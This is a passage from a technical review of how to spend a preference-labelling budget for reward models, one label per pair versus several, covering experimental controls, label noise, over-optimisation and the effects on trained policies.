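In the Google simulations, the models gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters also improved the estimate of each model's own distribution. A reward model states its probability directly, which weakens the case for applying the Google advice to it. If an experimenter scores those probabilities by squared error, repeated test labels do not help identify the better model under a fixed budget. Annotators contribute the same variation whether each pair gets one label or several, but collecting several means using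 fewer pairs, which adds more variation.

Several test labels per pair are still needed to check predictions on individual pairs, such as which pairs divide annotators. The number needed may also be higher than these simulations suggest, because they treat raters as interchangeable. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) modelled each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on the chatbot safety data.

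### Controls for a fair comparison

To attribute a difference between two reward models to the labelling design, an experimenter needs to control several other things:

- Test both models on the same pairs with the same labels, and use enough of them. If the models disagree on a fifth of pairs, a test set of 2,000 leaves a standard error of one percentage point in the difference between their accuracies.

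- Draw the pairs for both designs from the same source and the labels from the same mix of annotators. MultiPref has two crowdworkers and two experts per pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

- Give both designs the same opportunity to train well. Equal passes through the data favour the model with more pairs, but with equal numbers of updates, the model with fewer pairs sees each one more often and may overfit. A better approach is to choose the amount of training for each design on a common validation set, with the same number of attempts. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, stopping after two passes instead of three raised the baseline's MultiPref accuracy from 70.9% to 74.2%, but lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 52.6% to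 51.1%. Merely changing how they grouped pairs into batches added 0.9 points on MultiPref.

- Fix one rule for ties before looking at the results, and count discarded ties towards the budget. When Jha treated a split between two annotators in a group as a tie, crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 2.5% of all MultiPref pairs. When he settled splits in favour of response A where possible, and otherwise B, the figure was 29.8%.

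- Keep every prompt entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt, and Kaufmann and colleagues split it by pair. If every prompt had exactly two pairs, about 80% of test pairs would share a prompt with one of the 7,846 training pairs. With 2,615 training pairs, the figure would be about 27%. In a fixed-budget comparison, this overlap could therefore give single labelling an unfair advantage.

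- Repeat the experiment with new random draws of pairs and labels, using the same test split for both designs in each run. The baseline's MultiPref accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the 30 runs, so a one-point lead in a single run would be weak evidence for either design.

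## What experiments find on held-out accuracy

No published experiment seems to have compared ordinary reward models trained on one human label per pair with those trained on several, under the same annotation budget. The closest is a study of language models that act as judges, which used labels from another language model. Other experiments answer part of the question by comparing ways of using the same labels, or by measuring how much accuracy a reward model loses to wrong labels or gains from additional pairs.

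### 50,000 labels, spent two ways

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to read a prompt with two responses and write an estimate, such as 0.7, of the probability that an annotator would prefer the second response. They allocated 50,000 labels in two ways: ten for each of 5,000 pairs, or one for each of 50,000 pairs. The responses came from 11 open language models.

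For the repeated design, they averaged the ten labels into a soft label and used supervised training, in which the judge learns to write out that number. A single label does not give a share to copy, so for the other design they used reinforcement learning. The judge wrote 32 answers for each pair, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. Write p for the judge's estimate and y for the label, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. One version of the reward, the Brier reward, was

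1 − (p − y)².

The other version, the log reward, was the logarithm of the estimated probability of the annotator's choice. Both rewards are proper scoring rules, so on average they are highest when the estimate equals the preference share.

The test set had another 1,000 pairs with ten labels each. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the majority vote, and squared error is measured between the judge's estimate and the share of votes. The last column gives agreement on PandaLM, a separate test set with human labels.

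| Judge and training | Pairs × labels | Agreement | Squared error | Agreement on PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 82.1% | 0.103 | 72.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 87.1% | 0.076 | 73.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 85.5% | 0.093 | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 82.6% | 0.114 | 70.3% |
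| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 81.2% | 0.103 | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 85.8% | 0.089 | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 82.4% | 0.119 | 71.6% |

Single labelling with the Brier reward gave higher agreement than plain supervised training, by 3.9 points for Gemma and 3.1 points for Qwen. It also had the lowest squared error for both models. If two judges disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Luck in the choice of test pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the Gemma result, and slightly more likely to explain the Qwen result. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues report one score per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs.

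Qwen trained with the log reward had 50,000 pairs to learn from, but its agreement was 0.2 points below that of the plain supervised judge, and its squared error was higher. Changing the reward therefore mattered about as much for Qwen as changing the labelling design and the training method together. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward makes training unstable because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. If the judge gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the log reward falls from −0.7 to −4.6, while the Brier reward falls only from 0.75 to 0.02.

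### What else changed with the design

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single labelling to the greater variety of prompts. But the training method changed along with the design, and supervised training seems to have made poor use of the repeated labels. It treats the soft label as text, so if the label is 0.7, an answer of 0.6 is wrong in much the same way as an answer of 0.1. The Brier reward gives 0.6 nearly full credit.

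The results for untrained models suggest the same weakness. Li and colleagues took Gemma's probabilities for the two possible verdicts before any training and rescaled them with a single factor fitted on separate data. This gave a squared error of 0.084, lower than the 0.097 Gemma reached after supervised training on 50,000 labels. The single-label design was therefore compared with a method that did worse than rescaling the untrained model's probabilities.

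The amount of computation also differed. Supervised training made three passes through 5,000 pairs, while reinforcement learning made one pass through 50,000 pairs, with 32 answers for each. Both designs also included a copy of every pair with the responses in reverse order, so the supervised judge was trained on about 30,000 examples, while the judge trained with reinforcement learning generated about 3.2 million answers.

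Li and colleagues also compared the two designs using the same training method. They trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The resulting judge had better agreement and calibration than the untrained model, but worse than the judges trained on the larger set of single labels. This is their fairest comparison. Averaging the ten votes should not have put the repeated design at a disadvantage, because soft labels and separate labels have the same best estimate under the Brier reward, as they do under the Bradley-Terry loss.

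The amount of training may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues list one pass through the data in their reinforcement learning settings, which would give the 5,000-pair run only a tenth as many updates. A run with ten passes over the repeated labels would show whether the judge needed more pairs or only more updates.

Their labels also all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, rather than from human annotators. For each label, the researchers told it to judge as one of seven characters, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concise answers or an everyday user. The everyday user came up four times as often as any other. This gives a pool with known differences in taste, but the same model plays all seven characters. If they agree with one another more often than people do, a second label on a pair adds less than it would with human annotators, which favours single labelling.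 The same pool also labelled the test pairs, so a trained model that copied Gemini's mistakes scored higher for doing so.

The verdict of a judge that reads both responses together can also depend on which response comes first. When the responses were swapped, Gemma gave the same verdict on 83.8% of pairs after plain supervised training and on 89.3% after training with the Brier reward. For Qwen, the figures were 82.8% and 90.1%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, so the order cannot affect it. Any accuracy that the single-label judges gained by becoming less sensitive to order would not carry over to such a model.

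Ten labels per pair is an extreme design. With the same budget, a project could buy three labels for each of about 16,700 pairs instead of ten for each of 5,000, and would give up much less variety. The experiment supports buying many pairs over buying ten labels for each of a few, but it does not show whether one label per pair is better than three.

### The same judges tested on human labels

PandaLM has 1,000 test pairs, each labeled by three human experts, and Li and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct answer. The judge models were trained on Gemini's labels for other prompts, so this test measures how well that training transfers to human judgments.

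The advantage of single labelling nearly disappears here if the comparison uses the better version of supervised training, in which the judge also learned to write out the reasons Gemini gave for the vote share. On PandaLM, this version came within 0.7 points of the Brier-reward judge for Gemma and 1.1 points for Qwen, both less than the standard error of about 1.4 points. The Brier reward beat plain supervised training by 4.6 points for Gemma and 2.7 points for Qwen.

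The supervised judges do better on another measure, macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible outcome, including ties, and weights the outcomes equally. With reasoning, they scored 0.627 for Gemma and 0.642 for Qwen, compared with 0.622 and 0.556 for the Brier-reward judges. So on human labels, the fixed-budget result depends on the version of supervised training and on the measure.

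### Combined and separate labels on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues used human labels and ordinary reward models, but both sides of each comparison had the same labels on the same pairs.

Besides Bradley-Terry models, Zhang and colleagues trained regression models on HelpSteer2, which predict the helpfulness rating of each response on a scale from 1 to 5. All of them started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The accuracies were as follows:

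| Dataset and model | Combined labels | Separate labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry | 66.3% | 64.8% | +1.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry | 68.3% | 67.8% | +0.5 |
| HelpSteer2, regression | 66.9% | 67.5% | −0.6 |

Each test set had 500 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues scored the models against every annotator's label. To estimate the sampling error, we assume again that two models rank a fifth of the pairs differently. If annotators always agreed on those pairs, each pair would count fully for one model or the other, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2/500), or 2.0 points. If the annotator pool were evenly split on them, the four labels per pair would partly cancel out, and the standard error would be about 1.0 point. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

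By that estimate, the largest gap in the table is at most one and a half standard errors, and the other two are well below one. The reversed order for regression is what one would expect if the treatment made little difference. On MultiPref, an advantage of more than about 2.5 points for separate labels would be hard to reconcile with the data, but combining labels could still be better by several points. For a real gap of 1.5 points to be twice its standard error, the test set would need about 3,600 pairs with one label each.

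Differences in the amount of training are not an obvious explanation for the gaps. Separate labels give the model up to four times as many examples per pass, but Zhang and colleagues trained every model for up to ten passes, evaluated it four times per pass, and kept the best version.

Combining the labels instead of keeping them separate affected the models' confidence much more than their rankings. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on combined labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on separate labels.

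### How many labels make up for an error

Under a fixed budget, collecting three labels per pair instead of one reduces errors in the training data but cuts the number of pairs to a third. Without a direct test, choosing between them means comparing how much accuracy a reward model gains from fewer errors with how much it gains from more pairs.

Sun and colleagues varied label quality and quantity in simulations. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true ones, and assumed that annotators choose the better of two responses with probability σ(β × score gap). A larger β means more careful annotators, and most errors fall on pairs with similar scores. With 40,000 labels, they varied β so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. With β fixed at 1, they varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They repeated each setting five times, on responses from six language models.

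Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers, which learn from each response separately whether it won or lost. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased. The classifiers also improved more consistently with extra labels. This slightly favours cleaner labels, since most developers use the Bradley-Terry loss. However, Sun and colleagues measured the true score of the best response out of 500, not held-out accuracy, and they didn't test using fewer pairs to get cleaner labels.

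A simple calculation gives a rough exchange rate. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, at random. Among n labels, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by n(1 − 2e) on average, while the random variation in that number grows only with √n. To keep the same ratio of signal to variation, the number of labels must therefore grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2e)².

A majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 3e² − 2e³ but uses three labels per pair. The table shows how many labels each design needs to match 10,000 error-free labels on separate pairs:

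| Error rate of one label | Single labelling | Majority of three | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,300 | 30,900 | 0.7% |
| 18% | 24,400 | 43,700 | 8.6% |
| 28% | 51,700 | 78,700 | 19.1% |
| 38% | 174,000 | 241,000 | 32.3% |

A developer needs about 14 times as many labels at a 38% error rate as at 5%, but voting is a poor way to remove errors. Its disadvantage shrinks as labels get worse but never disappears, because a vote of three is worth at most 2.25 single labels, a limit it approaches as the error rate nears one half. The calculation assumes that new pairs are free and as informative as the old ones, and that the model can still learn from them.

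In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. Doubling the number of pairs raised held-out accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Gains were smaller on the other datasets and generally smaller for larger models. The paper also cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues of 1.1 points per doubling for summarisation. Tripling the number of pairs is about 1.6 doublings, so single labelling would gain about 1.7 points at the summarisation rate and 3.8 to 7.4 points at the SafeRLHF rate.

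In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of label errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's conversation dataset. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the accuracy of a small reward model (86 million parameters) by only 0.9 points. If annotators are right 82% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 91% of the time, and swapping 11% of the voted labels would bring the error rate back to that of single labels. By this estimate, voting adds about one point of accuracy. It may add less, because each further swap lowered accuracy more than the last, so removing errors from the original labels probably changes accuracy less than adding the same number does.

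Voting adds one point of held-out accuracy, while the extra pairs add at least 1.7. These figures come from different datasets and models, so they can't show which design would do better in a particular project, but they are consistent with the calculation that gives the advantage to labeling more pairs.

### Why accuracy hides label errors

Random errors have so little effect on held-out accuracy because they weaken preferences without reversing them. If a share f of labels is swapped at random, a preference share p becomes

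f + (1 − 2f)p.

If 80% of labels favour one response and 30% of all labels are then swapped, the share favouring it falls to 62%. That response still has the majority, so a reward model with enough data would rank the pair correctly, but with a smaller gap between the scores. When Shen and colleagues added errors, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. In Wu's experiments, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap for the small model, and swapping about 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion parameters.

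Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as very tolerant of errors. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. One that kept 79% of an accuracy of 65% would get only about 51% of pairs right.

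Severe label errors lower benchmark accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that, for models trained for five passes, RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary. Large datasets can still tolerate many errors. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 single labels were wrong, yet the trend with model size had nearly the same shape as with perfect labels. The paper's theory predicts the trend under noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, which is consistent with errors averaging out across pairs.

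It also matters which pairs are mislabelled. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps and, separately, on the 30% with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clear pairs changed the small model's preference on 23% of pairs, while swapping them on the close pairs changed it on 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Since annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, this might seem to strengthen the case for labelling those pairs repeatedly.

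But Wu's test is harsher than real annotation, because Wu made every close label wrong, and consistently reversed labels train the model on the opposite rule. An annotator who cannot tell two responses apart guesses and is right about half the time, which only adds noise. Voting also helps least on these pairs, since a majority of three guesses is still right only about half the time.

### Image datasets and a test that MultiPref would allow

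Researchers who train image preference models often buy many labels per pair, but no published study compares this with buying one label per pair at the same total cost. There also seems to be no fixed-budget comparison for video preference models.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a dataset of 918,315 image pairs. Three people judged each pair on four aspects, giving about 2.75 million judgements per aspect. With one person per pair, the same number of judgements could have covered three times as many pairs.

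The dataset for *HPSv3* (2025), another image preference model, goes much further, with 9 to 19 annotators per pair. Of the pairs labelled this way, training used only those with more than 95% agreement. If that figure is the share of annotators who chose the same image, only unanimous pairs qualify, because even 18 votes out of 19 fall short. If nine in ten people prefer the same image, nine annotators would be unanimous only 39% of the time, and each usable pair would require about 23 labels. Those labels could instead cover 23 pairs once each, so the filter would have to improve training a great deal to be worthwhile, and we can't know whether it does without comparing the two approaches.

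*CropReward* (2026), a model that judges how well a photograph has been cropped, uses its annotation budget more economically by varying the number of labels per pair. Five AI models first vote on each pair. Unanimous pairs go to two human annotators, pairs with four matching votes to four, and the most divided pairs to six, with some mixed votes falling in between. The extra labels therefore go to the pairs for which a single label is least reliable. But these pairs may also divide people evenly, in which case six labels will not produce a dependable winner.

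For text, MultiPref already contains the labels for the fixed-budget test outlined earlier. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that drawing labels individually at random can leave some annotators with only one or very few comparisons, unlike in a real project. The experimenter should therefore check that both designs have a realistic number of labels per person.

The test set could also be too small to detect the difference. If the gains per doubling that Shen and colleagues report and the value of cleaner labels estimated from Wu's experiment carried over to MultiPref, single labelling would lead by 0.7 to 6.4 points. A few hundred test pairs would be enough to detect a six-point lead. But if the two models ranked a fifth of the pairs differently, it would take about 16,000 test pairs, more than MultiPref contains, for a 0.7-point lead to be twice its standard error.

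## Whether the difference reaches the trained policy

Even if single labelling gives a more accurate reward model, users benefit only if the policy improves too. Held-out accuracy is measured on responses from a fixed dataset. Policy training favours responses with unusually high scores, some of which are high by mistake. It also moves the policy towards responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate predictions on the old responses are then little guarantee of accuracy on the new ones.

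### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy regret, the quality lost by optimising a policy against that model instead of the true reward. Nobody can observe the true human reward, so they trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data with a different share of labels swapped at random. They then used each model as the true reward for the other nine.

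They optimised policies with either best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes the policy itself. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

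A simple model in the same paper gives an idea of what a few points of accuracy are worth. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. It follows that best-of-n achieves this fraction of the improvement it would achieve with the true reward:

sin(π × (a − ½)),

where a is the reward model's accuracy against the true reward on the policy's own responses. At 70% accuracy the fraction is 0.59, and at 75% it is 0.71. The earlier estimate for MultiPref put single labelling ahead by 0.7 to 6.4 points. Starting from 70%, a lead of that size would make the improvement from best-of-n between 3% and 25% larger.

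Real reward models do not always behave this way. Stronger selection hardly ever lowered the true reward when the model trained on unswapped labels served as the true reward. When a model trained with 15% of labels swapped was used instead, stronger selection with nearly every other reward model eventually lowered the true reward, which is called over-optimisation.

Later work found a weaker link between reward model accuracy and policy improvement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for versions of accuracy designed to ignore harmless errors, and was sometimes negative. They also prove that some errors help. If a policy often writes mediocre responses and rarely writes excellent ones, scoring the mediocre ones correctly can keep it writing them for a long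 time, while scoring them too low pushes it towards the excellent ones.

Another reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to the responses the policy was likely to write. Over the same amount of training, it improved the policy less than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Small differences between scores slow training. They prove a minimum training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum. More accurate reward models were still usually less prone to over-optimisation.

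Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-n results, but that success in reinforcement learning depends partly on whether the reward model and the policy belong to the same model family. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had comparable benchmark scores, but one steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter policy and the other made its performance collapse.

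The reward models in these later comparisons often differed in size, origin and training data. In a test of labelling designs, the two reward models would differ only in their labels and choice of pairs, so Wen and colleagues' correlations are probably the better guide. Some failures would also affect both designs equally. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model led its policy to write longer and longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. If most annotators favour long answers, a majority vote will favour them too.

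### Score gaps and the penalty

Majority voting can change the policy even when it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Reinforcement learning usually maximises

average reward − λ × divergence from the starting policy,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises this gives each response a probability proportional to

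(its probability under the starting policy) × exp(reward / λ).

Only the ratio of reward to λ appears in the formula, which is why doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty.

Suppose 72% of the pool prefers A to B, and the starting policy writes only A and B, equally often. A reward model that fits single labels perfectly learns a score gap of 0.94. One that perfectly fits majority votes of three learns that A wins 81% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.44.

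| Training labels | Score gap | Penalty (λ) | How often the trained policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.94 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Majority of three | 1.44 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Majority of three | 1.44 | 0.76 | 87% |

With the same penalty, the two reward models produce different policies even though they rank the responses identically. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for an effect of better labels. Voting will look better than it is if the penalty is too strict for the single-label model, and worse if the penalty is already loose, because voting will then push the policy further into over-optimisation.

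Raising the penalty λ by about half removes most of the difference. Taking the majority label of three annotators widens the reward gap by a factor of 1.5 on very close pairs and 1.6 on pairs where 90% of annotators prefer the same response, so a single new value of λ works for nearly all pairs. When the number of annotators per pair, m, is large, the factor grows roughly with √m. Random label errors shrink the gap.

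A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the penalty separately for each reward model, with the same number of attempts. The experimenter could also compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model. Rescaling all reward models to a common range, as Razin and colleagues did, removes a uniform difference in scale. Standard group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does too, because it rescales the rewards among the responses to each prompt. Wen and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so their PPO results do not show how the penalty interacts with the size of the score gaps.

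Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Its divergence from the starting policy is also about log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model, or about 1.8 for 16 samples, so two reward models can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy without tuning.

Many of the experiments below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's β setting has the same role as λ. Majority votes make the policy's preferences stronger in DPO too, so β needs the same retuning.

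### Noisy labels and over-optimisation

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50% and trained policies with DPO on summaries and conversations. They used a large reward model to provide the correct labels and to judge how often the trained policy beat its starting version.

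Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half of the comparisons. Strengthening the penalty generally did not make up for the label errors, so retuning λ can correct for the size of the score gaps but not for wrong labels.

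These results suggest how much a policy could gain from voting on a fixed set of pairs. If single labels are wrong 18% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 8.6% of the time, which would raise the win rate by less than about nine points. At a 45% error rate, voting removes fewer errors, lowering the rate only to 42.5%, but each error does more harm, so the gain would be roughly five to eight points. Under a fixed budget, these gains would also have to outweigh the loss from training on a third as many pairs, and Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs.

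Experiments with separate reward models also find that label noise harms the policy. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), the policy's win rate was 74.3% when the reward model had clean labels and 48.7% when it had noisy ones. With noisy labels, the policy's quality fell late in training, and it moved further from its starting point. Smaller score gaps alone would have kept it closer, so the noise must have done more than shrink the gaps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise in the reward model's data lowered the true reward under every training algorithm tested.

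A theoretical result suggests that the difference may not reach the policy. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model that ranks responses correctly is sufficient for policy improvement, and that certain loss functions can recover the correct ranking from noisy labels. But improvement here means doing better than the starting policy, so cleaner labels could still produce a better policy.

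Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, looked more directly at disagreement between annotators. They simulated a varied pool with 13 annotators built from different language models and prompts, and swapped 25% of the labels at random. For comparison, they used GPT-4 with a single prompt. A new label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time for the varied pool with swapped labels, 35% for people and 10% for the single GPT-4 annotator.

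With labels from people or from the varied pool, policies improved at first, then got worse as optimisation continued. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, they showed no decline when GPT-4 also judged the results. Dubois and colleagues suspect that variable labels weaken the reward model and so contribute to over-optimisation. In further tests, the decline was strongest when the varied pool was combined with swapped labels, but it also seemed to occur with swapped labels alone.

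They then asked people to compare the resulting policies with a fixed OpenAI model:

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, consistent GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, varied simulated labels | 43% |

The seven-point lead for consistent over varied simulated labels is about three standard errors, which supports the view that label noise can affect the policy. But the human labels produced the best policy despite being far more variable than GPT-4's, so reflecting what users want seems to matter more than agreement between labels. Replacing a varied pool with one GPT-4 prompt also changes whose preferences the policy learns, whereas voting within the pool does not. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the seven points voting would recover.

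### Summaries chosen by agreement

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) carried an experiment on human labels through to a trained policy. They took comparisons with more than one annotator from OpenAI's summarisation data and formed four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set contained the comparisons with the highest agreement and another those with the lowest, and both favoured comparisons with many labels. The third matched the range of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample.

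They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each of the four sets and tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because a pair whose annotators split 11 to 11 has no majority to learn from.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations for the most accurate version of each reward model:

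| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The mixed-agreement set was best for coherence and relevance but much worse than the random and high-agreement sets for factual consistency. The random set did best on average across the four qualities. Overall accuracy did not show these differences. A policy trained against the mixed-agreement model might learn to write relevant summaries with factual errors.

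In the last step, the reward models were used to train a small summariser, and its output was scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The mixed set again gave the highest scores before the summariser began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. The high-agreement set produced an accurate reward model, but the summariser trained with it did not improve on two of the three versions of ROUGE. However, ROUGE may miss improvements that people would notice, because a good summary can use different words from the reference.

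The experiment tests which pairs to train on, not how many labels to buy for each. All four sets had 2,000 pairs, but the researchers did not hold the number of labels behind them constant. They could sort pairs by agreement only because OpenAI had already paid for repeated labels. Two of the comparisons they print had 22 votes each, and the same money would have bought single labels on 44 pairs. The study did not train a reward model on the extra pairs that single labeling would have allowed. The results are relevant to filters such as the one for *HPSv3*, which keeps only pairs with near-unanimous votes. In this experiment, keeping the pairs with the most agreement did worse than keeping a mixture.

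### Weighting annotators and keeping disagreement

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, used MultiPref to train policies while estimating how reliable each annotator was. Their method resembles that of Khetan and colleagues, with the policy in place of the image classifier. Suppose an annotator's estimated reliability is η and the current policy implies a probability s that the annotator's choice is the better one. The probability that the label is correct is then

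w = sη / (sη + (1 − s)(1 − η)).

With η = 0.9, a label that is likely under the policy (s = 0.8) gets a weight of 0.97. A very unlikely label (s = 0.05) gets 0.32, so training mostly pushes the policy towards the response the annotator rejected. The annotator's reliability then moves towards the average weight of their labels, and the process repeats.

Cao and colleagues count 227 annotators in MultiPref's training data. They compared ordinary DPO with the weighted version on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against reference answers. Each cell shows the length-corrected win rate, followed by the raw win rate.

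| Starting model | DPO | DPO with estimated reliability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% / 26.4% | 31.8% / 28.8% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% / 39.3% | 41.1% / 44.4% | 4.4 / 5.1 |

The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gain for Llama is fairly convincing and the gain for Mistral less so. The method is also sensitive to the starting reliability set for every annotator. On another dataset, with Mistral, it raised the length-corrected win rate by 7.0 points when that value was 0.9, but by only 2.4 points when it was 0.99.

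That other dataset did not record who gave each label, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. Since it still helped, much of the benefit may come from discounting labels that conflict with the policy, and less from telling careful annotators from careless ones. Neither requires two people to judge the same pair, so these results do not support buying repeated labels. Like the method of Khetan and colleagues, this one can also treat annotators with unusual tastes as unreliable, and a benchmark with one automatic judge would not detect the harm to users who share those tastes.

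Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, about three per response. They used DPO to train policies on all the ratings, the majority rating, unanimous ratings only, the first person's rating, or the average. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did.

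But training on every rating also provided about three times as many examples as training on one combined rating per response, so the policy may have benefited from more training. All five versions used the same responses, so in none of them did the money for the second and third ratings go to new responses, as it would have with single labelling. Lower toxicity also does not show that a policy is more helpful.

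### Policies trained under a fixed budget

No published study seems to have compared one label per pair with several under the same budget and then evaluated the trained policies. The experiments that fix the budget and evaluate policies instead vary which pairs people label. Han and colleagues did this with DPO, as described earlier. *Reviving The Classics* measured the reward of best-of-n responses as labels accumulated, and its experiments favoured choosing informative pairs.

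*RLTHF* (2025) combined labels from a language model with human labels on selected pairs. With 6–7% of the human labels, its DPO policies had a higher win rate than policies trained on a fully human-labelled dataset. They also did better than policies trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Choosing which pairs humans label can therefore improve the trained policy, but this result does not show whether a second human label on a pair is a good use of the budget.

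An experimenter could extend the MultiPref test outlined earlier to policies at modest cost by using best-of-n, which has no penalty to tune. Each reward model would be used to select one response per prompt from the same set of samples, and people outside the original annotator pool would compare the two selections. If one design won 53% of the comparisons, the test would need about 1,100 prompts on which the selections differed to put the result two standard errors from an even split. A test with reinforcement learning could follow, with the penalty tuned separately for each design.

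## How far the results carry over to other tasks and annotator pools

Text classification already has the fixed-budget test that reward modelling lacks. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared labelling 12,000 examples once each with labelling 4,000 examples three times each and taking the majority vote, so both designs used 12,000 labels. They drew the labels at random from four datasets that already had several human labels per example, which gave both designs the same source of examples and the same annotators.

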